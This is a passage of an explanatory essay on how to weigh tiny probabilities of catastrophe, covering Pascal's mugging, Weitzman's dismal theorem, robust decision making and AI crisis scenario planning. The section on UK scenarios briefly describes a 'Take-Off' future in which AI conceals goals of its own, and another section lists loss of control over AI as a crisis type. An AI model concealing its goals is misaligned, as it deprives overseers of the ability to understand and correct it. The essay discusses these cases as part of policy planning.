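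They base their approach on the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to price attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium. The instructions give the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the districts downwind, and the insurers calculate their losses.

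In the simplest mathematical version, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is then

average number of events per year × average loss per event

so an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and an average loss of $50 billion has an expected cost of $5 million a year. Nobody can fill in either number for an event that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and treat each new story as moving one from the last group to the second. From a more elaborate version of the model, they conclude that under reasonable assumptions about costs, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. They also conclude that the writers and the underwriters should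 stay independent, and that the stories should include causes and possible remedies.

Keeping the two jobs apart makes sense, because experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises sharply raised their probabilities for futures they had just imagined. But the underwriters still read the stories, and nobody has shown that a vivid story misleads its reader less than its writer. The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers estimate what they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that is. Underwriters would have to estimate the likelihood from base rates, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps involved, or by using their own judgment.

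Forecasters would also have to decide which event they are assigning a probability to. A bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday has practically no chance of happening, so the useful figure is the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. Two scenarios set in different cities may belong to the same class, and adding their probabilities would then count that class twice.

The claimed advantages come from analysing the model, and forecasts based on history alone are easy to beat when the events have never happened. A trial could give underwriters stories about rare events whose outcomes will be known within a year, some written by a separate team and some by the underwriters themselves, and compare the scores of the resulting forecasts. To detect a tenfold error in forecasts of around 0.1 per cent, the trial would need hundreds of independent stories in each group.

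## How much weight a small probability should carry

Once forecasters have put a number on an unlikely disaster, somebody has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. For a protective measure, this gives a break-even probability, above which the measure is worth its cost:

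break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented)

Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on a measure that would cut the loss from a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the disaster happens, the measure saves $1 trillion, so the break-even probability is $2 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 0.2 per cent. The measure is worth buying whether the chance of disaster is 1 or 3 per cent, so the government does not have to know which is right.

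The other figures are estimates too. If the measure would prevent only a hundredth of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 2 per cent. If the disaster would leave people so poor that each dollar mattered twice as much to them, the break-even probability falls to 0.1 per cent. Economists usually allow for this by applying the rule to utility (how much outcomes matter to people) instead of money.

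### Uncertainty of a factor of ten

Suppose the government's best guess is 0.1 per cent, half the break-even probability, but this could be ten times too high or ten times too low. If the three figures are equally likely to be right, the measure has these expected results:

| Chance of the disaster | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
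| 1% | $10 billion | +$8 billion |
| Average: 0.37% | $3.7 billion | +$1.7 billion |

The measure is worth buying even though the best guess of the chance, 0.1%, is below the break-even point. This is because the chance would be 0.9 percentage points higher if the guess were ten times too low, but only 0.09 points lower if it were ten times too high.

This does not justify every precaution against an uncertain risk. If the forecaster reached 0.1 per cent by averaging over the possibilities, that figure already includes the uncertainty, and the measure is not worth its cost. The result also depends on giving the higher estimate enough credence. If the only candidates were 0.01 and 1 per cent, the government would need at least 19 per cent credence in the higher one to justify the measure.

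It could be worth paying for research before deciding whether to buy the measure. A government that knew which row of the table was correct would buy the measure only in the 1 per cent case, for an expected gain of about $2.7 billion. Research that identified the correct row would therefore be worth up to $1 billion, if the answer came in time.

### How people weigh small probabilities

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect theory* that people replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for most others. A 1 per cent chance, for example, would usually get a weight of more than 1 per cent. They thought this might help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

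In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight of a probability p:

weight = p^δ ÷ (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

They estimated δ from the choices of 25 graduate students, and the median was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For losses, the formula gives:

| Probability of the loss | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
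|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4% | 17% | 45% | 77% | 95% |

The fourfold weight at 1 per cent is a smoothed estimate from somewhat uneven answers. The typical student treated a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing $200 was treated as equivalent to a certain loss of $3, only 1.5 times the expected loss.

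If a government gave a weight of 4 per cent to a 1 per cent chance of the $10 trillion loss, it would pay up to $40 billion for the measure instead of $10 billion. For a one-in-a-million chance, the formula gives a weight about 70 times too high, but that figure is unreliable because Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. They warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

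These students read the odds on a screen. In experiments that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, people instead learned the odds by repeatedly sampling each option and seeing what it paid. They tended to choose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Psychologists call this difference in choices the description-experience gap.

Small samples explain part of it. Someone who samples an option 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent. Those who do see it will see it in at least 5 per cent of their draws, which brings the expected average across everyone to 1 per cent.

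People know an unused technology only by description, so a stated 1 per cent chance of disaster may worry them more than it should. After 20 years without an accident, its operators may rely on their experience and treat a 1 per cent annual risk as zero. The same technology could therefore get too much caution before it is used and too little afterwards. This is a long extrapolation from small gambles with exact odds, since people who read about a new technology often get a frightening story and a disputed number. Working out the break-even probability before looking at the estimate partly protects against both errors.

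### Pascal's mugging

Someone who follows the expected-value rule exactly faces a different problem, because a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and wrote that he had no satisfactory solution. In his version, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the problem involves no infinite values and is therefore separate from the known paradoxes of infinity.

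The best-known version is a short dialogue by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and to be willing to repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected reward is

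10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days

for the price of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. A lower credence would not have saved him. If it had been a thousand times smaller, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as much.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't rely on magic. The mugger wants a free pint of beer and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's fate. Anyone seeking money for a speculative technology could argue the same way, by claiming a tiny chance of benefiting enormous numbers of future people.

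### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found a similar problem in an ordinary economic calculation. Economists assume that extra consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. On a common version of this assumption, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. To value a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption, economists multiply its value in each possible future by that future's probability and add the results.

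If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the probabilities of very poor futures fall so fast that the total expected harm is finite. But economists must estimate the width from a limited record. Averaging over the widths consistent with that record gives a distribution with fatter tails, in which the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall much more slowly.

Suppose the probability of a future falls with the 30th power of the number of times consumption has halved, and each halving makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable. Going from 10 halvings to 11 reduces the probability by 94 per cent, which outweighs the fourfold increase in value, so the 11th halving adds less to the total than the 10th. Going from 100 to 101 reduces the probability by only 26 per cent, so the contribution nearly triples. After about 21 halvings, each further halving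 adds more than the one before, so the total is infinite. More data would raise the power and move this turning point further out, but no finite amount of data would remove it.

Weitzman keeps the total finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. His dismal theorem is that the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as that willingness to pay grows. Let λ be the value of civilisation per person, as a multiple of normal consumption. If each halving again makes an extra unit four times as valuable, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe of probability q is

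qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

For a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, this is 33 per cent if λ is 100, roughly the figure economists use for one person's life. It is 83 per cent if λ is 1,000 and 98 per cent if λ is 10,000. Nobody knows which value of λ is right, so the model cannot determine how much to spend.

Weitzman guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5 per cent chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 per cent chance of causing more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 studies of climate sensitivity and a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He called them "wildly uncertain", but objected to treating small probabilities as zero just because they are imprecise.

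### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution matters, but he argued that the theorem rarely applies because the necessary conditions are limited. He developed the argument in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). For the theorem to hold, the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such low consumption has to fall too slowly to offset this.

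Treating near-zero consumption as infinitely bad has an absurd consequence. If an asteroid collision would reduce consumption to zero, and people could deflect the asteroid for $10 trillion, they would have to pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus finds it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely so.

To test the condition on probabilities, he used a simpler model in which the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to consumption raised to a power k. The value of an extra unit is proportional to consumption raised to the power −α, so α = 2 gives the fourfold increase per halving. The total is then infinite only if α is at least k + 1. He estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values between about 2.3 and 4.5, depending on which declines he counted. If k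 is 3, α must be at least 4, which means that each halving of consumption makes an extra unit at least 16 times as valuable. He considered this higher than the levels economists normally observe.

These national disasters are an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which a ruined planet could not do. Six decades of records also provide little evidence about events that happen once in many thousands of years, which was the reason for the fat tail.

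In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) conceded that capping the losses or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. But the answer then depends heavily on where the economist puts the cap, as the jump from 33 to 83 per cent shows. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three widely used models of the climate and the economy. Two did not support the theorem, but the third did at low discount rates, which give future losses nearly as much weight as present ones.

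Planners can check whether very unlikely events matter for a particular decision by repeating their analysis with lower probability cut-offs. Nordhaus gives the example of planners who consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can then try cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. If the safe distance hardly changes, they can ignore the more extreme earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres as the cut-off falls, the policy depends on the choice of cut-off.

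He also points out that an enormous expected loss does not necessarily justify enormous spending. If no programme could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the budget for deflecting smaller ones.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to stop tiny probabilities from controlling decisions is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

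Whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how people describe it. A disaster with a 1 in 12,000 chance each year is below Buffon's threshold in any single year, but its chance over 50 years is about 0.4 per cent, which is above it. A government that reviewed its risks annually would never buy the $2 billion measure, while one that planned for 50 years would. Splitting a disaster into many detailed scenarios can also put it below the threshold, because each scenario may be improbable enough to ignore. A defender of thresholds can insist on using the total probability of a class of disasters, but then has to justify the choice of class.

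Another remedy is to put a limit on utility. Bostrom's Pascal values every extra happy day as much as the last. If no reward could be worth more than a million days to him, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. But someone already close to the limit would refuse even very small risks of losing everything, whatever the reward. Suppose the best possible future has a value of 1, losing everything has a value of 0, and the person's present outlook is worth 0.999999. This person would refuse a one-in-500,000 risk of losing everything. Limits on how bad things can get raise the problem that Weitzman identified, since the answer depends on the limit. Economists can choose a utility function that makes the answer less sensitive to the limit, but in doing so they are judging how bad a catastrophe would be.

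The third remedy is to believe claims less as the stakes rise. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying the wallet's contents tenfold but a much lower chance of repaying them 2,000 times over. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) observes that the mugger does not object to this reasoning. If Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a larger promise never improves the offer.

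The mugger gets round this by asking for Pascal's credence that he will keep any promise at all. Pascal's answer of one in 10 quadrillion sets a minimum for his credence in every particular promise, so the mugger can win by promising enough. To avoid setting a minimum, Pascal would have to give the claim a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could then change his mind, not even seeing the mugger perform miracles.

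Pascal could also argue that keeping the wallet has its own tiny chance of an enormous reward, perhaps from another being who dislikes muggers. This resembles Hansson's test, in which an equally plausible opposite effect cancels a mere possibility. But the two chances would have to match almost exactly, because a large enough promised reward would magnify any difference between them. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his expected utility estimates, and the two consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

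### A chain of attractive swaps

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any way of avoiding the mugger's conclusion has unwelcome consequences. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but has only 99.9 per cent of the original chance of winning. This seems a good trade, and the same offer is repeated for each new ticket. After 50,000 swaps, the person has about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die at once.

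There are three ways to respond. One can accept the final ticket, which looks reckless. One can refuse one of the swaps, which looks timid because it gives up an enormous gain to avoid a very slight increase in risk. Or one can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first, which means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

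Ignoring probabilities below a threshold, or putting a limit on utility, leads to the timid response. With Buffon's threshold, for example, the 9,206th swap would turn a valuable ticket into a worthless one, although it lowers the chance of a payout by only a thousandth of its previous value. Being more skeptical of larger promises does not help, because the probabilities are fixed in the example.

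Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the reckless response. Fanaticism is the view that a gamble with any chance of winning above zero, however small, is better than any certain benefit if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson grants that this is hard to believe but thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for instance, that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect. Someone who thinks the total value of the world has an upper limit must know how close the world already is to that limit, which could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

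Wilkinson's argument is about what to prefer once the probabilities are known. In practice, nobody can estimate a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, because the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far larger than that. Someone who accepts fanaticism may still have no idea whether paying the mugger or keeping the wallet offers the better chance of an enormous reward.

### One per cent and one in 10 quadrillion

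People sometimes dismiss any concern about an unlikely disaster as a Pascal's mugging, but the probabilities in these examples differ enormously:

| Example | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 20°C of eventual warming, on Weitzman's rough estimate | 1 in 100 |
| Break-even point for the $2 billion measure | 1 in 500 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| In two centuries, an asteroid of a size that strikes once in 100 million years | 1 in 500,000 |
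| The mugger keeping his promise | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| The last ticket paying out | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Insurers and engineers routinely deal with 1 per cent chances, and the expected-value rule works well for them. Such a chance is far above Buffon's threshold, and planners can justify acting on it without astronomical stakes. If Weitzman's estimate for extreme warming is even roughly right, it supports a strong case for cutting emissions without the dismal theorem. The infinity in the theorem comes from much more extreme futures. In the illustration with the 30th power, consumption in these futures has fallen to less than a two-millionth of its normal level.

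Most published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are also in the ordinary range. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration gave a median estimate of 0.12 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is 12 times Buffon's threshold of 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody can justify such estimates is a better objection than the claim that the risk is too small to count.

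Anyone who ignores chances below some threshold should apply it to the whole programme rather than to each person's contribution. Suppose the $2 billion measure would reduce the chance of a disaster from 1 to 0.9 per cent, and 20 million taxpayers each pay $100 towards it. Each payment reduces the chance by one in 20 billion, on average. If every taxpayer ignored chances below one in 10 billion, none would pay for a measure that they all considered worth buying. EA Forum compares this kind of contribution to voting, which people do not usually regard as a mugging even though a single vote rarely decides an election.

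## Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

A break-even probability settles an argument only if everyone's estimate of the chance of disaster falls on the same side of it. Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on preparing for advanced AI, and one adviser gives rapid progress a 1 per cent chance while another gives it 60 per cent. They may still agree on roughly how well each plan would work under slow, steady or rapid progress, and some decision rules need only that information.

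The table gives invented payoffs for three plans, where higher numbers are better. Under Wait, the government spends nothing until progress is clearly fast. Under Hedge, it trains specialist staff and writes emergency plans. Under All-in, it spends as though rapid progress were certain.

| Plan | Slow | Steady | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 6 | −40 |
| Hedge | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| All-in | 0 | 4 | 10 |

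### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule is to choose the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −40 for Wait, 2 for Hedge and 0 for All-in, so the choice is Hedge. Because the rule depends only on worst payoffs, it would rank a plan with a payoff of 3 in every future above Hedge, even though that plan's payoff is 5 points lower than Hedge's if progress is slow, 4 lower if it is steady and only 1 higher if it is rapid.

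Minimax regret takes missed opportunities into account too. Regret is the difference between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best available plan would have yielded there. If progress is slow, for example, Wait yields 10 and Hedge yields 8, so Hedge has a regret of 2. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again Hedge:

| Plan | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Maximum regret |
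|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Hedge | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All-in | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

To see what this means for the two advisers, leave out steady progress and let p be the chance of rapid progress. Wait has a higher expected payoff than Hedge if

10(1 − p) − 40p > 8(1 − p) + 2p

which is true when p is below 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. All-in beats Hedge when p is above 50 per cent. The first adviser would therefore choose Wait and the second All-in. If the government chooses Hedge, each adviser expects to lose about 1.6 points compared with their favourite plan. If it chooses All-in, the first expects to lose 9.4, and if it chooses Wait, the second expects to lose 26. Hedge is neither adviser's first choice, but it is the easiest for both to accept.

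The advisers also don't have to agree on how bad the disaster would be. If Wait yielded −400 with rapid progress instead of −40, both rules would still pick Hedge, but the break-even probability would fall from 4.5 to about 0.5 per cent.

A serious weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change which of the other plans it selects. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that yields −50, −20 and 20. The best payoff for rapid progress is now 20, so Hedge's maximum regret rises from 8 to 18. All-in's stays at 10, and the rule therefore switches from Hedge to All-in, even though the crash programme itself has a maximum regret of 60. Maximin avoids this problem because it scores each plan by its own worst payoff, without comparing plans within a future.

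### Robust decision making

Three futures are too few for most real decisions. RAND researchers developed robust decision making, which tests plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as a way to use computers to make better decisions without making better predictions.

The method is an alternative to "predict-then-act" planning, in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and harm and prepares for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such planning can fail. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19 that people without symptoms could spread.

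Robust decision making has five main steps, which the government in the example could follow like this:

1. Planners list the options and decide what counts as failure. Here the options are Wait, Hedge and All-in, and a plan fails if its payoff is below zero.
2. They run each option through many futures. A computer model might combine different speeds of AI progress with different costs, staff shortages and degrees of international cooperation to produce 1,000 futures.
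3. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails. Suppose Hedge fails in 120 of the 1,000 futures. A search finds that 100 of these failures are among the 125 futures in which METR's time horizon doubles in under four months and training staff takes more than two years. These two conditions account for 83 per cent of the failures (100 ÷ 120), and Hedge fails in 80 per cent of the futures that meet them (100 ÷ 125).
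4. They revise the plan and run it again. If the government also hired experienced staff from industry, Hedge might fail in only 40 futures, and planners could ask whether that is worth the extra cost.
5. They choose signposts, which are measurements that show what kind of future is arriving, and triggers, which are the values at which the plan changes. For example, the government might move to All-in if the doubling time is below four months in two successive readings.

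Unlike in conventional scenario planning, the important scenarios emerge only at the third step, as descriptions of what would make a particular plan fail. According to Schmitt Olabisi's post *Dealing with deep uncertainty*, the people affected help to define good and bad outcomes and to rule out futures that nobody can logically argue for. A commenter on the post adds that analysts typically count failures when searching for the conditions under which a plan fails, and use regret to compare plans.

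Planners usually look for a plan that does well enough in most futures, even if it is the best plan in few of them. Philosophers call this robust satisficing. The approach is most useful when planners have many options to combine and a model that all sides accept. If they know the probabilities well, they can maximise expected value instead, and if they have only two fixed options, they have little to revise.

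### The Colorado River and the Thames

Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a companion to Lempert's chapter, describe how planners have applied the method to water supply and climate policy. One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River. For a study that appeared in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs:

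1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures

Analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, was most likely to fall too low when the river's average flow dropped below its historical level and a drought lasted for years. The study tested four packages of measures, including conservation, reuse and desalination. The packages reduced the number of failures but did not eliminate them.

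The study did not commit the states to any of the packages. Its clearest practical result was a follow-up programme, begun in 2013, in which working groups developed proposals for conservation and reuse. The states had been negotiating over the river for decades and might have pursued these measures anyway, so it is hard to tell how much difference the method made.

Signposts had a more visible effect on the Thames. As *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* explains, planners wanted to know how high London's flood defences would have to be to last until 2100. Building too low could let the city flood, and building too high would waste taxpayers' money. Climate models could not give the planners a reliable local forecast, so they adopted a series of possible upgrades and chose to monitor sea level and other conditions to decide when each was due. In 2023, a review moved the deadline for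 raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

### How the list of futures decides the plan

In the invented example, the government may think rapid progress is too far-fetched to include. If it considers only slow and steady progress, Wait has a maximum regret of 1, Hedge 2 and All-in 10, so minimax regret now picks Wait. Or someone may add a fourth future with even faster progress, in which Wait yields −100, Hedge −30 and All-in 5. The payoffs in the original three futures are the same throughout, but the choice changes:

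| Futures on the list | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, steady | Hedge | Wait |
| Slow, steady, rapid | Hedge | Hedge |
| Slow, steady, rapid, even faster | All-in | All-in |

The main objection to these methods is that choosing which futures to consider implicitly involves a judgement about their probabilities. If slow and steady progress are equally likely, Wait has a higher expected payoff than Hedge only when the chance of rapid progress is below about 1.2 per cent. A government that leaves rapid progress off the list and chooses Wait is acting as though the chance were below that figure, but never has to state or defend that assumption.

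Counting failures has the same problem as the principle of indifference, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the futures. Wait fails in one of the three original futures. If the analyst splits the rapid future into five versions, Wait fails in five out of seven, although its maximum regret is still 50.

Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. One of their worries is that the rule may seem sensible only because people implicitly assign probabilities to the futures. A plan that succeeds in 95 per cent of futures is safe only if the other 5 per cent are not much more likely than the rest.

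One reply from supporters of robust planning is that planners can choose the futures by a rule announced in advance. Mengesha and colleagues accept that bias may be unavoidable and try to make it visible. They commit to a few dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario for every combination. This makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient future, but somebody still has to choose the dimensions.

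Others rely on judgment. In a forum discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter conceded that the charge of arbitrariness was justified and that focusing on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but still thought that existing methods for finding relevant scenarios, along with some judgment calls, would be better than the usual way of making policy.

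Planners can also introduce probabilities at the end. Once they know that the choice between Wait and Hedge depends on whether the chance of rapid progress exceeds about 4.5 per cent, they can ask the advisers only whether it does. This is the best reply when only a few uncertainties matter, because the advisers can ignore every disagreement that would not change the plan. However, planners who do this can no longer claim to do without probabilities.

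The last reply is that an adaptive plan can still work when the list of futures is bad. The Thames planners did not need to predict the sea level in 2100 correctly, because they could change the plan as the sea rose. This works for changes that happen slowly and that somebody measures. It is less reassuring for a sudden disaster, or for one that nobody listed and that therefore has no signpost.

Some philosophers ask what planners can conclude from possibilities alone. Planners who have graded their possibilities, as Betz recommends, could apply a decision rule to the verified futures first, then apply it again with the merely articulated ones added. If rapid progress is merely articulated, the minimax regret choice is Wait for the first set and Hedge for the second. The government then knows that its choice depends on whether to take that future seriously. In *Accounting for Possibilities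 in Decision Making*, Betz treats decision rules as arguments in a policy debate, alongside arguments that may not concern consequences. On this view, maximin gives the government a reason to choose Hedge, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### The UK's AI scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. The first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), identified five major uncertainties, including how capable AI would be and who would control it. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

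The updated set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), also has five scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and conceals goals of its own. The report gives no probabilities and states that estimating them is outside its scope. Likelihood still played a part in the method, because removing 19 combinations from the first set required judgments about what was plausible.

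The first set also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, so that every scenario would challenge policymakers. A policy could perform well in all five and still be a poor choice if AI turned out to be easy to manage. To balance risks and opportunities better, the second set includes "Augmented Growth", in which an economic boom creates many new jobs.

The scenarios omit any new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them. The first set does recommend some "low regret" measures, such as reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely and strengthening international cooperation. It uses the phrase loosely, because the scenarios are stories without payoffs from which to calculate regret. The summary of the 2026 set suggests using the scenarios for early warning but does not list signposts to watch.

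### RAND's signposts for AGI

In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss many forecasts but endorse none. They report, for example, that experts in a large survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. They recommend using such forecasts to build scenarios, and compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan, which a government should plan for even if it thinks one is unlikely.

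The review is much more specific about signposts than the UK scenarios. It recommends tracking AI's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, its share of AI research, its effects on productivity, the results of spending more on computing, and abilities that matter for national security. It also gives two examples of triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress:

- AI systems show that they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
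- AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Both are hard to measure. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, far longer than any of METR's current tasks. METR's study of Anthropic estimated how much AI had sped up research, not the share of research it had automated.

The first trigger could also come too late. Suppose a government needs 18 months to prepare and the time horizon doubles every four months. In that time it would double 4.5 times, which is a factor of about 23. For the preparations to be ready when the time horizon reached 80 hours, work would have to start at

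80 ÷ 23 = 3.5 hours

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level, with a time horizon of more than five hours. A trigger has to allow for how long the response takes, so the slowest preparations may have to begin before any dramatic sign appears. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for measurable effects before activating support for displaced workers, but must build the programmes in advance.

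They also warn against using signposts as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning when AI crosses them. The proposed triggers would therefore start a reassessment but leave the response open.

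Automatic triggers can work when everyone accepts the measurement. Under rules adopted in 2007, Arizona and Nevada receive less Colorado River water when forecasts put Lake Mead at or below 1,075 feet at the start of the year. The US government declared the first such shortage in 2021. AI has no measure as widely accepted as a lake's water level.

When a response is left open to reassessment, governments and companies may use the reassessment to delay. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file what they would do in specified scenarios, including their thresholds for action and the resources they would commit. They could also post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act. Mengesha acknowledges that a badly chosen threshold could cause false alarms, which would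 weaken the system's credibility, or missed alarms, which would allow harm to build up.

### Planning for an AI crisis

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way for governments to decide which capabilities to build before a crisis. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their library has 28 scenarios without probabilities. The full method would rate 65 government capabilities against each scenario, according to whether a capability would help, whether a government could deploy it in time, whether anything could replace it and how much harm it might do to others.

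A government could then apply several decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help without serious side effects. A second rule counts only the scenarios in which it would be decisive, and a third counts only those in which it would help and nothing could replace it. Mengesha and colleagues call the third rule "minimax", but it doesn't use payoffs and differs from minimax regret.

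In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive help. Mobilising institutions passed it in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed it in 32 per cent, the highest share. If most rules do give similar rankings, a government could start building some capabilities before its members agree on how much risk to accept.

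The pilot is too small to establish this. The team did the rating itself, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities and gave each at most two ratings. It also used simple scales, and the rankings may be similar partly because several of the rules count the same ratings.

The main objection also applies to this proposal, and Mengesha and colleagues admit that "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". Seven of the 28 scenarios threaten human existence, so they make up a quarter of the total when every scenario counts equally. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team chose the most severe one. A government that thinks such crises are much less likely than this would need to weight the scenarios, which means estimating the probabilities that the method is meant to avoid.

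The proposal covers which capabilities a government should have, but sets no triggers for paying for those needed only in some futures. Mengesha and colleagues describe this omission as deliberate, but also as a limitation. However, they recommend revising the library at signposts agreed in advance, because the US scenarios, which focused heavily on terrorism, kept shaping plans long after the threats had changed.

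There is little evidence that any of these approaches improves AI policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its earlier scenarios to test policies, which shows that officials find the scenarios useful but not that the policies improved. Sarma and colleagues offer a framework and examples, and the crisis-planning pilot showed only that a small team could fill in part of the matrix. Testing is also lacking outside AI. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically assessed whether such methods suit decisions in which many uncertain conditions interact.

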